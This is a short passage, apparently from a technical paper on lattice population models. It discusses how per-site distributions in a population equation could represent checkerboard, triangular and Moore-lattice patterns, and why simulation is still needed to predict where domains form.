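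A population equation could represent a regular pattern with a separate distribution for each site of the unit cell: two for a checkerboard, three for the triangular patterns and four for those on the Moore lattice. The actions of each site's neighbours would be drawn from the other distributions. Such equations could show whether a known pattern survives at a given α and λ, but they would need the pattern as an input. Predicting where domains form and meet would still require simulating the lattice.
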